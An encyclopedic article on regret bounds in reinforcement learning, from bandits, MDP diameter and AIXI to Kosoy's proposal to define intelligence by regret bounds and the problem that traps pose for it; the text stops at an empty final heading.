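# Regret bounds as a measure of general intelligence in reinforcement learning

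## Agents, environments and regret

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how agents learn to act by trial and error. An agent starts without knowing its environment. After each action it receives a number, called the reward, and it aims to collect as much reward as it can. Regret is the amount of reward the agent loses, compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start, because it has to try actions to find out which ones work. Researchers have proved upper bounds on regret for many kinds of environment. In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed that such a bound, if it held over a suitable class of environments, could serve as a definition of intelligence.

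### The interaction cycle

At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor movements and packets it sends over a network, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal.

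The *history* is the full list of actions, observations and rewards so far. A *policy* is a rule that chooses the next action from the history, possibly with some randomness. An *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward from the history and the latest action. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of every possible history, which is the product of the probabilities of its successive actions, observations and rewards. An *agent* here is a policy together with its way of learning. A policy can include learning because it uses the whole history, so it can act differently as the history grows. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 throughout.

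This model treats the agent as separate from its environment and able to affect it only through its actions. Leike points out that this assumption fits a chess program well but a real robot less well, because the robot's computer is part of the environment.

The *value* of a policy in an environment is the reward one should expect from it. There are two common ways to add rewards up. One is the plain sum over a fixed number of steps $T$. The other is a discounted sum, in which a reward $k$ steps ahead counts only $\gamma^k$ times as much as a reward now, for some discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, write the discounted value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$, seen from the start, in effect as

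$$V_\mu^\pi=\mathbb{E}_\mu^\pi\Big[(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{k+1}\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\mu^\pi$ is the average over everything that can happen when $\pi$ meets $\mu$, and the factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. Discounting gives the agent an effective horizon. With $\gamma=0.99$, all rewards beyond the first 459 steps together carry less than 1% of the weight; with $\gamma=0.999$ the same point comes after 4,603 steps.

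### Markov decision processes and their diameter

The simplest environments are multi-armed bandits, named after slot machines. The agent picks one of several arms, each of which gives rewards according to its own fixed probabilities, and observes only the reward.

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) adds states. The next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, so the agent doesn't need to keep track of how it reached the current state. For example, suppose a robot moves between a depot, a corridor and a charging room. Moving between the depot and the corridor takes one step in either direction. The door from the corridor to the charging room sticks, so each attempt to go through it takes one step and succeeds with probability 1/4. From inside the charging room, the door always opens. The robot therefore needs an average of four steps to reach the charging room from the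 corridor and five from the depot, but only two to return from the charging room to the depot.

The largest of these times is five, and that is the *diameter* of this MDP. Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the measure: for each pair of states, take the policy that gets from one to the other fastest on average, and then take the worst pair. In symbols,

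$$D=\max_{s,s'}\ \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{steps from } s \text{ to } s' \text{ under } \pi\big].$$

If the door opened on only one attempt in a hundred, the diameter would be 101. If it never opened from the inside, the diameter would be infinite, and the charging room could be a trap, where one wrong step permanently reduces long-term reward. The diameter affects regret because an agent that explores may end up in a poor part of the MDP and need about $D$ steps to return to a good one.

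Most reinforcement learning theory deals with MDPs, which is a severe restriction. An opponent who studies the agent's earlier games responds to the whole history, so the current board position does not determine the opponent's next move. Leike notes more generally that learning agents are not Markov, so an environment containing another learner need not be an MDP with respect to the agent's observations. Treating each complete history as a state would make the environment Markov, but no state would occur twice, and algorithms for MDPs typically rely on returning to the same states. General reinforcement learning therefore lets the environment depend on the whole history.

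### Regret

Over the first $T$ steps, the regret of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ is

$$R_T(\pi,\mu)=\max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]-\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big].$$

The left-hand term belongs to the *comparator*, here the best policy for someone who knows $\mu$. Such a person knows the odds of each gamble but not how it will turn out. Regret in this form is undiscounted and never negative.

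Suppose a bandit has two arms, one of which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5. Pulling the better arm 1,000 times gives an expected reward of 600. An agent that spends 100 of those pulls on the worse arm expects $900\times0.6+100\times0.5=590$, so its regret is 10. A quicker way to calculate regret, which *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (2017) sets out for any number of arms, is to multiply each arm's shortfall in expected reward by its expected number of pulls and add the results. Here that gives $0.1\times100=10$.

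The definition has to compare expectations because luck alone moves the total over 1,000 pulls by about 15 in either direction, so an agent with a regret of 10 will quite often finish above 600. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives this as a reason to measure bandit agents against the arm with the best average, because such fluctuations grow like the square root of the number of pulls and would hide much smaller differences between agents.

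A regret of 10 after 1,000 pulls does not show whether the agent is learning. It may be an agent that pulls the worse arm one time in ten for ever. It may also be one that pulls it less and less often, say $\sqrt{10T}$ times in the first $T$ pulls. The two agents are level at 1,000 and then part company:

| Pulls | Regret, worse arm always 10% of pulls | Regret, worse arm $\sqrt{10T}$ times | Average loss per pull |
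|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 0.01 and 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.01 and 0.001 |
| 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 and 0.0001 |

Regret is *linear* if it grows in proportion to time, so the agent keeps losing the same amount per step however long it runs. *Sublinear* regret grows more slowly than time, so the average loss per step goes to zero, though total regret may keep growing. A theorem of Lai and Robbins implies that an agent that does well on every bandit of this kind must have regret that grows at least logarithmically in $T$. Early bad luck can make the better arm look worse, and an agent that stopped trying that arm would never discover the mistake.

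### Worst case and average

In any single environment, an agent can have zero regret without learning anything. For example, a rule that always pulls the left arm of a two-armed bandit has zero regret if the left arm is better. Regret is informative only over a class of environments, where the agent must handle whichever one it meets. A *regret bound* is a proved upper limit on regret that holds for every environment in a stated class, and a class is *learnable* if a single agent achieves sublinear regret in all of its environments.

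Auer and colleagues proved that, with high probability, their algorithm's regret over $T$ steps in an MDP with $S$ states, $A$ actions and diameter $D$ is at most of order $DS\sqrt{AT}$, apart from logarithmic factors. (Their comparator earns the best possible long-run average reward at every step, so its total differs from the maximum above by at most order $D$.) Quadrupling the number of steps doubles this bound, so the bound on average regret per step halves. The bound is about twenty times as high for the robot with the very sticky door as for the robot with the ordinary one.

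Worst-case regret is the largest regret an agent has anywhere in the class. *Bayesian regret* is instead an average over the class. It requires a prior $w$, which assigns each environment a weight for how likely it is:

$$BR_T(\pi)=\sum_{\mu} w(\mu)\,R_T(\pi,\mu).$$

In one two-armed bandit, the left arm has a reward rate of 0.6 and the right arm 0.5. In a second bandit, the rates are swapped. The prior gives the first bandit a probability of 99%. After 1,000 pulls, an agent that always pulls left has regret 0 in the first bandit and 100 in the second, so its worst-case regret is 100 but its Bayesian regret is only 1. If the improving agent from the table does equally well in both bandits, its regret is 10 in each, and its Bayesian regret is therefore also 10, which is worse than that of the always-left agent. After ten million pulls, the improving agent does better, with a Bayesian regret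 of 1,000 compared with 10,000 for the always-left agent.

A worst-case bound is a stronger guarantee than a Bayesian one, since an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses a similar step to extend a guarantee that holds uniformly over a class of MDPs to every prior on that class. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that an algorithm with a good Bayesian bound can still learn poorly on hard MDPs. Regret in $\mu$ is at most $BR_T(\pi)/w(\mu)$, so if Bayesian regret is sublinear, regret is sublinear in every environment with positive weight. But if $w(\mu)$ is one in a billion, it may take an extremely long time for this bound to become informative.

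### Long horizons and discount factors near 1

Sublinear regret is a property of the limit as $T$ grows. For discounted reward, the corresponding limit is the discount factor approaching 1, and the two limits are easy to confuse.

With a fixed discount factor, the early steps, when the agent knows least, always carry a fixed share of the weight. An agent that pulls the worse arm for its first 100 pulls and the better arm from then on has a total regret of 10, however long it runs. When $\gamma=0.99$, its discounted value falls short of the best possible by about 0.063, and later good play cannot reduce this shortfall. The shortfall is about 0.0095 when $\gamma=0.999$ and 0.001 when $\gamma=0.9999$. The discounted counterpart of sublinear regret is therefore a shortfall that vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Changing the discount factor also changes the goal, and may change the best policy,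 whereas the same agent can be run for longer.

When future rewards are heavily discounted, an optimal policy can have linear undiscounted regret. Suppose an agent must choose once between a reward of 1 for ten steps followed by nothing, and nothing for ten steps followed by a reward of 1 on every later step. At $\gamma=0.9$, the first option has the higher discounted value, 0.65 against 0.35. The policy that takes it is therefore optimal for that discount factor, but its undiscounted regret is $T-20$ for $T$ above 20.

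### Kolmogorov complexity, the universal prior and AIXI

Bayesian regret needs a prior, and the usual choice for the class of all computable environments favours simple ones, as measured by *Kolmogorov complexity*. The complexity $K(x)$ of an object $x$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal machine, which is a machine that can run any program. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a list of a million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than the list itself. Leike and Hutter (2015) recall in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that changing the machine changes $K$ by at most a constant, because one machine can imitate another using a translation program of fixed length. No algorithm can compute $K$ in general.

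The *universal prior*, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in 1964, gives each computable environment $\nu$ the weight $w(\nu)=2^{-K(\nu)}$. Every extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program gets about one part in a thousand and one that needs 20 bits gets about one part in a million. Every environment gets some weight. (Leike and Hutter use a slightly wider class, which includes environments that may stop responding.) Averaging all the environments with these weights gives a single mixture environment, usually written $\xi$. Running the universal machine on a program made of coin flips, and calculating the probability that it prints a given sequence of observations and rewards, gives essentially the same mixture. As the history grows, weight shifts from environments that predicted it badly to those that predicted it well.

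*AIXI*, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the agent that acts optimally in this mixture. In the version with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps, and with $e_t$ short for the observation and reward at step $t$, its action is

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\big(r_t+\cdots+r_m\big)\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-|p|}.$$

The AIXI formula is easiest to read from the right. The innermost sum covers every program $p$ that, run on the universal machine $U$ with the agent's actions as input, reproduces the history so far and continues it in a particular way. Each program has weight $2^{-|p|}$, where $|p|$ is its length, and the sum of these weights measures how plausible that continuation is. This sum is multiplied by the reward the continuation would bring. The calculation then works back from the last step to the present, summing over what the environment might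 return and choosing the best action at each of the agent's turns. AIXI therefore chooses the action with the highest expected future reward, given all computable explanations of its past and a preference for short ones. Nobody can run AIXI, because the sum over programs is uncomputable.

AIXI is defined as the policy that maximises expected reward averaged over all computable environments under the universal prior. It is therefore optimal on average, but it does not get the highest reward in every environment (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, *From AGI to ASI*, 2026). *Universal Intelligence* (2007) proposes this average, the Legg–Hutter score, as a measure of machine intelligence. AIXI also has the lowest possible Bayesian regret under the same prior and over the same lifetime, because the comparator's reward does not depend on what the agent does.

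The lowest possible regret may still be large, and an average does not show how well AIXI performs in any particular environment. If values lie between 0 and 1, an environment of complexity 100 contributes at most $2^{-100}$ to the total, so an agent could earn nothing there and its average would hardly change. More experience does not always fix this. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes choices of universal prior under which AIXI never comes to act optimally.

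## What a regret bound says about an agent's competence

Kosoy defines intelligence as the ability to make choices that effectively promote one's goals in an environment one does not fully know. An agent with this ability should have low regret in many different environments. Kosoy therefore proposed in 2018 that an agent counts as intelligent if it satisfies a strong enough regret bound over a general enough class of environments.

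The proposal did not include a regret bound. Kosoy presented the search for one as a research programme that starts from AIXI and its defects. AIXI satisfies no useful regret bound over all computable environments, because in some of them a single wrong action does permanent damage.

A definition of this kind depends only on what an agent achieves, not on how it works. A planner, a neural network and a huge table of fixed responses would all qualify if their regret stayed within the bound. Kosoy planned to look first for bounds that an agent could meet with unlimited computing time, then for algorithms that could meet them in practice.

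### Guarantees in each environment

AIXI is already optimal on average under the universal prior, but Kosoy explained in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) why this is not enough. The agenda aims for a *frequentist guarantee* that, under stated assumptions, the agent comes to act optimally in whichever environment it is in. Regret bounds are the most common such guarantee in reinforcement learning.

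Kosoy's first argument defines learning in terms of behaviour, so that an agent has learned a fact when it behaves optimally given that fact. An agent that has learned which environment it is in therefore behaves optimally for that environment. A regret bound shows which environments an agent can learn to handle and how long this takes. Average performance across environments shows neither, because an agent can score well on average while learning nothing in some of them.

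Kosoy also points out that we observe only one universe. An agent that does well on average over a vast collection of possible universes may still do badly in ours.

The remaining argument, which is the weakest, comes from evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who could gather berries and run away from lions, yet humans can also write code and design rockets. Kosoy takes this as a hint that some guarantee across environments underlies human intelligence. But evolution may have given humans a prior that suits this universe and guarantees nothing elsewhere. It would still be puzzling that a prior selected for gathering berries and escaping lions also suits rocket design.

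### Bayesian regret and average value

Regret averaged over a prior does not meet Kosoy's demand, because it ranks agents exactly as average reward does. Let $V_\mu^\pi$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ over $T$ steps, and let $V_\mu^*$ be the comparator's. Then

$$BR_T(\pi)=\sum_\mu w(\mu)\big(V_\mu^*-V_\mu^\pi\big)=\underbrace{\sum_\mu w(\mu)\,V_\mu^*}_{C}\;-\;\sum_\mu w(\mu)\,V_\mu^\pi .$$

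$C$ does not depend on the policy $\pi$, so for a fixed prior and a fixed number of steps it is a constant, and Bayesian regret is $C$ minus the agent's average value. The agent with the lower Bayesian regret therefore has the higher average value. In the earlier example with two bandits, where the prior gave one of them a probability of 99%, $C$ is 600 for 1,000 pulls. The always-left agent has an average value of 599 and a Bayesian regret of 1, while the improving agent has an average value of 590 and a Bayesian regret of 10. The Legg–Hutter score is also an average value, so Bayesian regret would rank agents the same way if it used the same prior and added up rewards in the same way.

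The constant is still useful, because we can't tell whether an average value of 599 is excellent or poor without knowing that 600 was attainable.

Worst-case regret and worst-case value can rank agents differently. Suppose the class includes an environment in which no action ever earns reward. Every agent's worst-case value is then zero, so worst-case value cannot separate good agents from bad ones. But every agent also has zero regret in that environment, so adding it to the class does not change worst-case regret.

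### The class, the rate and the comparator

A regret bound specifies a class of environments, a rate at which regret may grow, and a comparator. In *Theory of general reinforcement learning*, Lattimore asks how to measure intelligence and raises a question about each of these parts: what is the largest class of environments in which learning is possible, how fast can an agent learn, and what loss should one measure?

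A weak comparator can make a regret bound almost worthless. Auer and colleagues describe a case in which the comparator starts each step from the agent's current state and only the immediate reward counts. An agent that always takes the largest immediate reward then has zero regret, even if it never visits the states with the best rewards. But Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026) note in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* that comparators that start from the agent's current state permit sublinear regret without assuming that the agent can recover from a bad state. This is possible because the comparator has to start from the bad state too.

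Even with the same comparator, it may be impossible to say which of two agents is better. UCRL2, the algorithm of Auer and colleagues, has regret that grows like $\sqrt T$ in a fixed MDP. They also give a version that restarts on a schedule, for MDPs that change a fixed number of times. Its regret, measured against the best policy for each period, grows like $T^{2/3}$. After a trillion steps, $\sqrt T$ is one million and $T^{2/3}$ is 100 million. The restarting version has a guarantee for a wider class of MDPs, but its regret bound grows faster. Which agent is preferable depends on whether the environment will change.

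The same conflict can arise between two settings of one algorithm. *Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* (2026) presents a bandit algorithm whose user must choose an increasing function $f$. The algorithm's regret eventually grows like $f(T)^2\log T$, which favors a slowly growing $f$. But this guarantee applies only once $f(t)$ exceeds a number $D$, which depends on the arms and is unknown to the agent. If $D$ is 20, $f(t)=t^{1/4}$ exceeds it after 160,000 steps and gives regret of order $\sqrt T\log T$, while $f(t)=\ln t$ takes about 485 million steps but gives regret of order $(\log T)^3$.

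No choice of $f$ removes the problem. The paper proves that for every algorithm and every number of steps, the class contains a bandit in which the algorithm's regret up to that step is linear. An agent can therefore have sublinear regret in each environment of a class even though no sublinear bound with fixed constants holds for all of them.

Regret bounds only partially order agents. This is a bigger problem for a measure of intelligence than for a definition of it. A definition can fix one environment class, one regret rate and one comparator, so that an agent either meets the standard or fails it, but a measure would also have to rank the agents that meet it.

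### The bound for UCRL2

UCRL2 records what happens each time it takes an action in a state. It uses these records to work out which MDPs are still plausible, picks the one that would allow the highest average reward, and follows the best policy for that MDP. It plans again whenever the number of times it has tried some action in some state doubles. The agent earns the high reward if its optimistic guess is right, and otherwise collects data that help rule the guess out.

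For an MDP with $S$ states, $A$ actions and diameter $D$, Auer and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret of UCRL2 after $T$ steps is at most

$$34\,D\,S\sqrt{A\,T\,\log(T/\delta)} .$$

The form of this bound follows from a rough calculation. After $n$ tries of an action in a state, the agent's estimates of the next-state probabilities are off by about $\sqrt{S/n}$ in total. This error can reduce reward by up to $D$ times that amount, because the agent may need $D$ steps to recover from a wrong move. Summing $1/\sqrt n$ over $N$ tries gives about $2\sqrt N$. There are $SA$ state-action pairs, and the sum over all of them is largest when the $T$ steps are split equally among them, which gives about $2\sqrt{SAT}$. Multiplying by $D\sqrt S$ gives a total regret of order $DS\sqrt{AT}$.

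For an MDP with 10 states, 4 actions and diameter 20, and with $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is $13{,}600\sqrt{T\log(T/0.05)}$, where log is the natural logarithm. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret over $T$ steps cannot exceed $T$, so the bound is informative only when it is below $T$.

| Steps | Bound on total regret | Bound on regret per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 56 million | 56 |
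| 1 billion | 2.1 billion | 2.1 |
| 4.7 billion | 4.7 billion | 1 |
| 556 billion | 56 billion | 0.1 |

An agent could earn nothing for the first 4.7 billion steps, or 148 years at one action per second, and still satisfy the bound. The bound guarantees an average loss of at most 0.1 per step only after 556 billion steps, even though the environment is small enough to describe on a single sheet of paper.

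### What no agent can avoid

Some regret is unavoidable. Auer and colleagues proved that for every algorithm, there is an MDP with $S$ states, $A$ actions and diameter $D$ in which its expected regret after $T$ steps is at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$, provided that $S$ and $A$ are at least 10, $D$ is at least $20\log_A S$ and $T$ is at least $DSA$. The example above has too few actions and too small a diameter for this theorem, but would meet both requirements with 10 actions instead of 4. Every algorithm would then have an expected regret of at least 671 after a million steps in some MDP of that size.

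Lower bounds on regret help us judge an agent's competence because they separate its failings from the difficulty of its task. A regret of 671 does not show that an agent is poor if no agent could guarantee less.

*Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) gives a version of the argument that makes the source of the loss easy to see. The states come in pairs, one with reward 0 and one with reward 1. From the rewarding state, every action leads back to the unrewarding state with a small probability $p$. From the unrewarding state, a few actions lead to neighbouring pairs, and each of the others leads to the rewarding state with probability $p$, except for a single action in a single pair, which does so with the slightly higher probability $p+\varepsilon$. With 40 states and 10 actions, the agent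 has 140 candidates to check for this better action.

Telling a probability of $p+\varepsilon$ from $p$ takes about $p/\varepsilon^2$ tries. With $m$ candidates, $T$ steps are therefore too few to find the better action if $\varepsilon$ is about $\sqrt{pm/T}$. An agent that misses it loses about $\varepsilon/(4p)$ per step, for a total of order $\sqrt{mT/p}$. In this construction, $m$ is roughly $SA/2$ and $p$ is roughly $2/D$, so the total loss is of order $\sqrt{DSAT}$.

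Shihab and colleagues kept track of every term and raised the lower bound's constant from 0.015 to between 0.0152 and 0.0291, depending on the size of the MDP. The highest value requires at least 100 states and 100 actions, a large diameter and a long run. They also warn against dividing the upper bound's constant, 34, by the lower bound's. The 34 multiplies $DS\sqrt{AT\log(T/\delta)}$ in a bound that holds with high probability, while the 0.015 multiplies $\sqrt{DSAT}$ in a bound on expected regret. Two constants are comparable only if everything else in the two bounds is the same, including what the agent knows beforehand.

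### The tightest current bounds

Apart from constants and logarithms, the upper bound for UCRL2 exceeds the lower bound by a factor of $\sqrt{DS}$, or about 14 for 10 states and diameter 20. Later work closed this gap and also replaced the diameter with a smaller quantity, the *bias span*. The bias span is the largest difference in long-run total reward that the choice of starting state can make to an agent that acts optimally. It is never larger than the diameter and can be much smaller. Suppose that the robot with the sticky door could earn the best available reward in any of its three rooms. It would lose nothing by starting in the wrong one, so the span would be zero however badly the door stuck. (Regret would not vanish, since the robot would still have to learn which action pays best in each room. Shihab and colleagues therefore count any span below 1 as 1.)

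*Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) presented the first polynomial-time algorithm whose regret grows like $\sqrt{HSAT}$, where $H$ is the bias span.

The algorithm achieves a regret rate of $\sqrt{HSAT}$, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing the span in advance. An earlier algorithm had reached the same rate, but it needed to know the span and to solve optimisation problems for which no efficient method was available. The rate matches the lower bound, so no algorithm can improve on it in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors.

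An algorithm may take a very long time to reach a good regret rate. Zamir and colleagues calculate that Boone and Zhang's algorithm reaches its rate only after about $H^{10}S^{40}A^{20}$ steps, which is about $10^{65}$ for 10 states, 4 actions and a span of 20. Their own algorithm, from March 2026, has the tightest bound so far and needs about $H^2S^3A$ steps, or 1.6 million in the same example. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they show the scale of the improvement but do not predict when a program would begin to do well. In deterministic MDPs, where each action always leads to the same next state, the new algorithm's regret hardly grows with time.

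Besides its main term, every such bound has a part that does not grow with $T$. Zamir and colleagues also show that this part can be proportional to the span $H$ if the agent knows $H$ in advance, but that otherwise no algorithm can bring it below order $H^2SA$.

### Proved bounds and actual regret

The figure of 4.7 billion steps in the UCRL2 example comes from the proof, and the agent may learn much sooner. A regret bound is an upper limit, often a very loose one, because each stage of the proof allows for the worst case.

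The same agent, behaving in the same way, can also have several valid bounds. Auer and colleagues proved a second bound for UCRL2, in which expected regret grows only like $\log T$. It contains the factor $1/g$, where $g$ is the difference in average reward between the best policy and the next best, so it is of little use when these two policies are almost equally good.

Comparing two agents by their published regret bounds partly compares the skill of the people who wrote the proofs. If a regret bound is to define intelligence, an agent must qualify by keeping its actual regret within the bound in every environment of the class. A proof can establish this, but an agent might meet the standard before anyone could prove it.

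### Loss during learning and competence afterwards

Regret is the total loss from the first step onwards. Auer and colleagues chose it to assess performance during learning, whereas much earlier work had assessed only the agent's final policy. A single regret figure does not separate performance during learning from the quality of the final policy. After 1,000 pulls, the earlier bandit agent that gave up the worse arm after pulling it 100 times has the same regret as one that pulls it one time in ten for ever.

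An agent with sublinear regret cannot keep making mistakes at a constant rate forever, but any particular later action may still be bad. For example, an agent that chooses the worse arm of a two-armed bandit on pulls 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has sublinear regret, even though its mistakes only become rarer and never stop.

Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measure competence after training. At each step, they subtract the value of the agent's action from the value of the best action, assuming optimal play from then on in both cases. They add up these losses over an episode in the deployment environment and compare the total with the average loss per episode in training. Part of the gap comes from differences between the environments, and part from how well the agent generalises.

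They trained a neural network on two small simulated tasks in which the environment replaced 10% of the agent's actions with random ones, then tested it without the replacements. The gap was about 35 in a taxi task and 207 in a cliff-walking task. Penalising large weights in the network, a standard technique, reduced these figures to 15 and 150 at its best setting. The taxi result is rough, since the gap of 35 varied by about 23 between five runs. The gap also grew when they made the training environment more random, and so less like the test environment.

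A regret bound covers such a change only if its class of environments includes ones that change, as it does for the restarting version of UCRL2. But regret includes the reward lost through a failure that a test of knowledge would miss. Qian and colleagues point out that an agent may have learned the optimal values perfectly and still act badly, because it does not choose the actions with the highest values.

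### Prediction as the model case

A bound as general as the one Kosoy wants already exists for passive prediction, in which a predictor gives probabilities for the next symbol in a sequence and its predictions do not affect what comes next. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give the argument in a few lines in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*.

They measure performance by *log loss*. A predictor that gave probability $q$ to the symbol that actually came loses $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, which is 0 if it was certain and 1 if it gave the symbol an even chance. Over a whole sequence $x$, the loss of predictor $\nu$ is $\log_2(1/\nu(x))$, where $\nu(x)$ is the product of all the probabilities it gave. Now combine many predictors $\nu_i$ with weights $w_i$ into a mixture $\xi(x)=\sum_i w_i\nu_i(x)$. The mixture is at least as large as any one of its terms, so $\xi(x)\ge w_i\nu_i(x)$,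 and taking logarithms gives

$$\log_2\frac{1}{\xi(x)}-\log_2\frac{1}{\nu_i(x)}\;\le\;\log_2\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

The left side is the regret of the mixture against predictor $\nu_i$. Under the universal prior, $w_i$ is $2^{-K(\nu_i)}$, so the right side is $K(\nu_i)$, the complexity of that predictor in bits. If $\nu_i$ gives the environment's true probabilities, the universal predictor's total extra loss is at most the environment's complexity, however long the sequence is.

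For example, suppose a 100-bit program generates the sequence without randomness. The universal predictor then loses at most 100 bits in total. It loses at least one bit each time it gives the correct symbol a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 100 times, however long the sequence is.

The class here contains every computable environment, the comparator is given the true one, and regret never exceeds a fixed limit, however much time passes. But the universal predictor is uncomputable, and no computable predictor can take its place. Ebtekar and colleagues recall that for any computable predictor there is another, about equally fast, that confidently predicts the opposite. On a sequence that the second predictor gets right, the first can fall behind without limit.

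Ebtekar and colleagues also sharpen the bound. An opponent's complexity can overstate how much information its program contains about the data, since the program may include a long list of unrelated random numbers. The researchers show that, up to a constant, the universal predictor's regret is at most the information about the data that the opponent's program contains and the universal predictor did not already have. An opponent can therefore beat the universal predictor by a wide margin only if information about the data was built into its program.

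The argument does not apply to agents that act. A predictor sees the next symbol regardless of what it predicted, so each observation tests all of its hypotheses. An agent sees only the result of the action it took, and that action may also determine which rewards it can still obtain. The inequality still limits how badly a universal agent predicts the consequences of its own actions, but it does not limit the reward the agent misses by never trying other actions.

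## Why irreversible mistakes rule out a regret bound for all environments

An agent can ruin its prospects on its first step, before it has learned anything, so no agent can satisfy a useful regret bound over all computable environments. Two very simple environments are enough to prove this.

### The two buttons

An agent must press one of two buttons, A or B, at the first step. In environment X, pressing A brings a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and pressing B brings a reward of 0, whatever the agent does later. Environment Y is the same with the buttons swapped. Kosoy put this example to a critic in 2018, calling the two outcomes Heaven and Hell. In Kosoy's version, an agent that hesitates for more than a minute goes to Hell automatically, so waiting doesn't help.

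Before the first press, the agent has seen nothing that could tell X from Y, so it presses A with the same probability $p$ in both. The comparator knows which button is good and collects a total reward of $T$. Therefore

$$R_T(\pi,X)=(1-p)\,T,\qquad R_T(\pi,Y)=p\,T .$$

The two regrets add up to $T$, so at least one is $T/2$ or more. An agent that tosses a coin has a regret of $T/2$ in both environments, and no agent can guarantee less. If there are 100 buttons and only one is good, then by the same argument, every agent has a regret of at least $0.99\,T$ in some environment.

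Since $T/2$ grows linearly with time, no agent has sublinear regret in both X and Y, so the class containing just these two is not learnable. Adding environments does not make it learnable, because the agent would still need sublinear regret in both X and Y. Each can be described in a few lines of code, so both belong to the class of all computable environments, which is therefore not learnable either. The proof holds however the agent chooses, so it applies to AIXI and anything more powerful. AIXI would press whichever button has the higher expected reward under its prior, with zero regret in one environment and a regret of $T$ in the other.

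Regret still grows linearly when averaged over a prior that gives both environments positive weight. If the weights are $w_X$ and $w_Y$, the two environments contribute $w_X(1-p)T+w_Y\,pT$ to this Bayesian regret, which is at least $T$ times the smaller weight. AIXI has the lowest Bayesian regret of any agent under the universal prior, and that regret still grows linearly. Discounting does not change this, since the agent's normalised value is below the optimum by $1-p$ in X and by $p$ in Y for every discount factor.

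The bound for UCRL2 is consistent with this, because no agent can get from Hell to Heaven, so the diameter is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. In such environments, the behaviour that gives an agent a good bound elsewhere is dangerous. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that algorithms with sublinear regret over sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. For example, suppose a robot earns 0.9 per step and has never pulled a certain lever. UCRL2 plans for the most favourable MDP consistent with its observations. In that MDP the lever leads to a reward of 1, so the robot pulls it.

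### What counts as a trap

A trap is an action after which a substantial part of the attainable long-term reward is lost for good. For finite MDPs, Kosoy makes this exact by letting the discount factor approach 1. Let $V(s,\gamma)$ be the best normalised value attainable from state $s$, and let $Q(s,a,\gamma)$ be the best value attainable if the agent first takes action $a$. Then $a$ is a trap in state $s$ if

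$$\lim_{\gamma\to1}Q(s,a,\gamma)\;<\;\lim_{\gamma\to1}V(s,\gamma).$$

An irreversible action is a trap only if it lowers the agent's long-run value. Suppose the robot's sticky door never opens from the inside. If the robot can earn 0.8 per step outside the charging room and only 0.3 inside, entering is a trap because it lowers the robot's long-run value from 0.8 to 0.3. If the robot could also earn 0.8 inside, entering would still be irreversible, but it would not be a trap because the robot would lose nothing in the long run.

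An ordinary mistake, such as a wrong turn that loses the robot five steps of reward, adds regret that shrinks to 0 as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but the trap in the charging room still adds 0.5 in the limit.

The critic in the 2018 discussion objected that a ban on traps would exclude every world with a second law of thermodynamics, since such a world never returns from high entropy to low. Kosoy answered that a trap is an action that loses value compared with the best available action, so every state has at least one action that isn't a trap. If the universe ends in heat death whatever anyone does, even the best actions lead there, so heat death doesn't make any action a trap.

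Kosoy acknowledged an awkward consequence of this answer. Suppose that all reward stops after a million steps, whatever the agent does. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, those steps carry less and less weight, and the value of every action tends to zero. A first move that forfeited all the reward would then not count as a trap. With $\gamma$ fixed at 0.999, the same move loses practically all of the value. Kosoy therefore prefers a fixed discount factor for such worlds, with a trap defined as an action that loses a substantial fraction of the value. This definition is vague, since someone has to decide what fraction is substantial.

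Whether an action is a trap also depends on the information available to the comparator. If a coin toss inside the environment decided which button was good, even the comparator could do no better than chance, so neither button would be a trap.

### Whether to give up regret bounds

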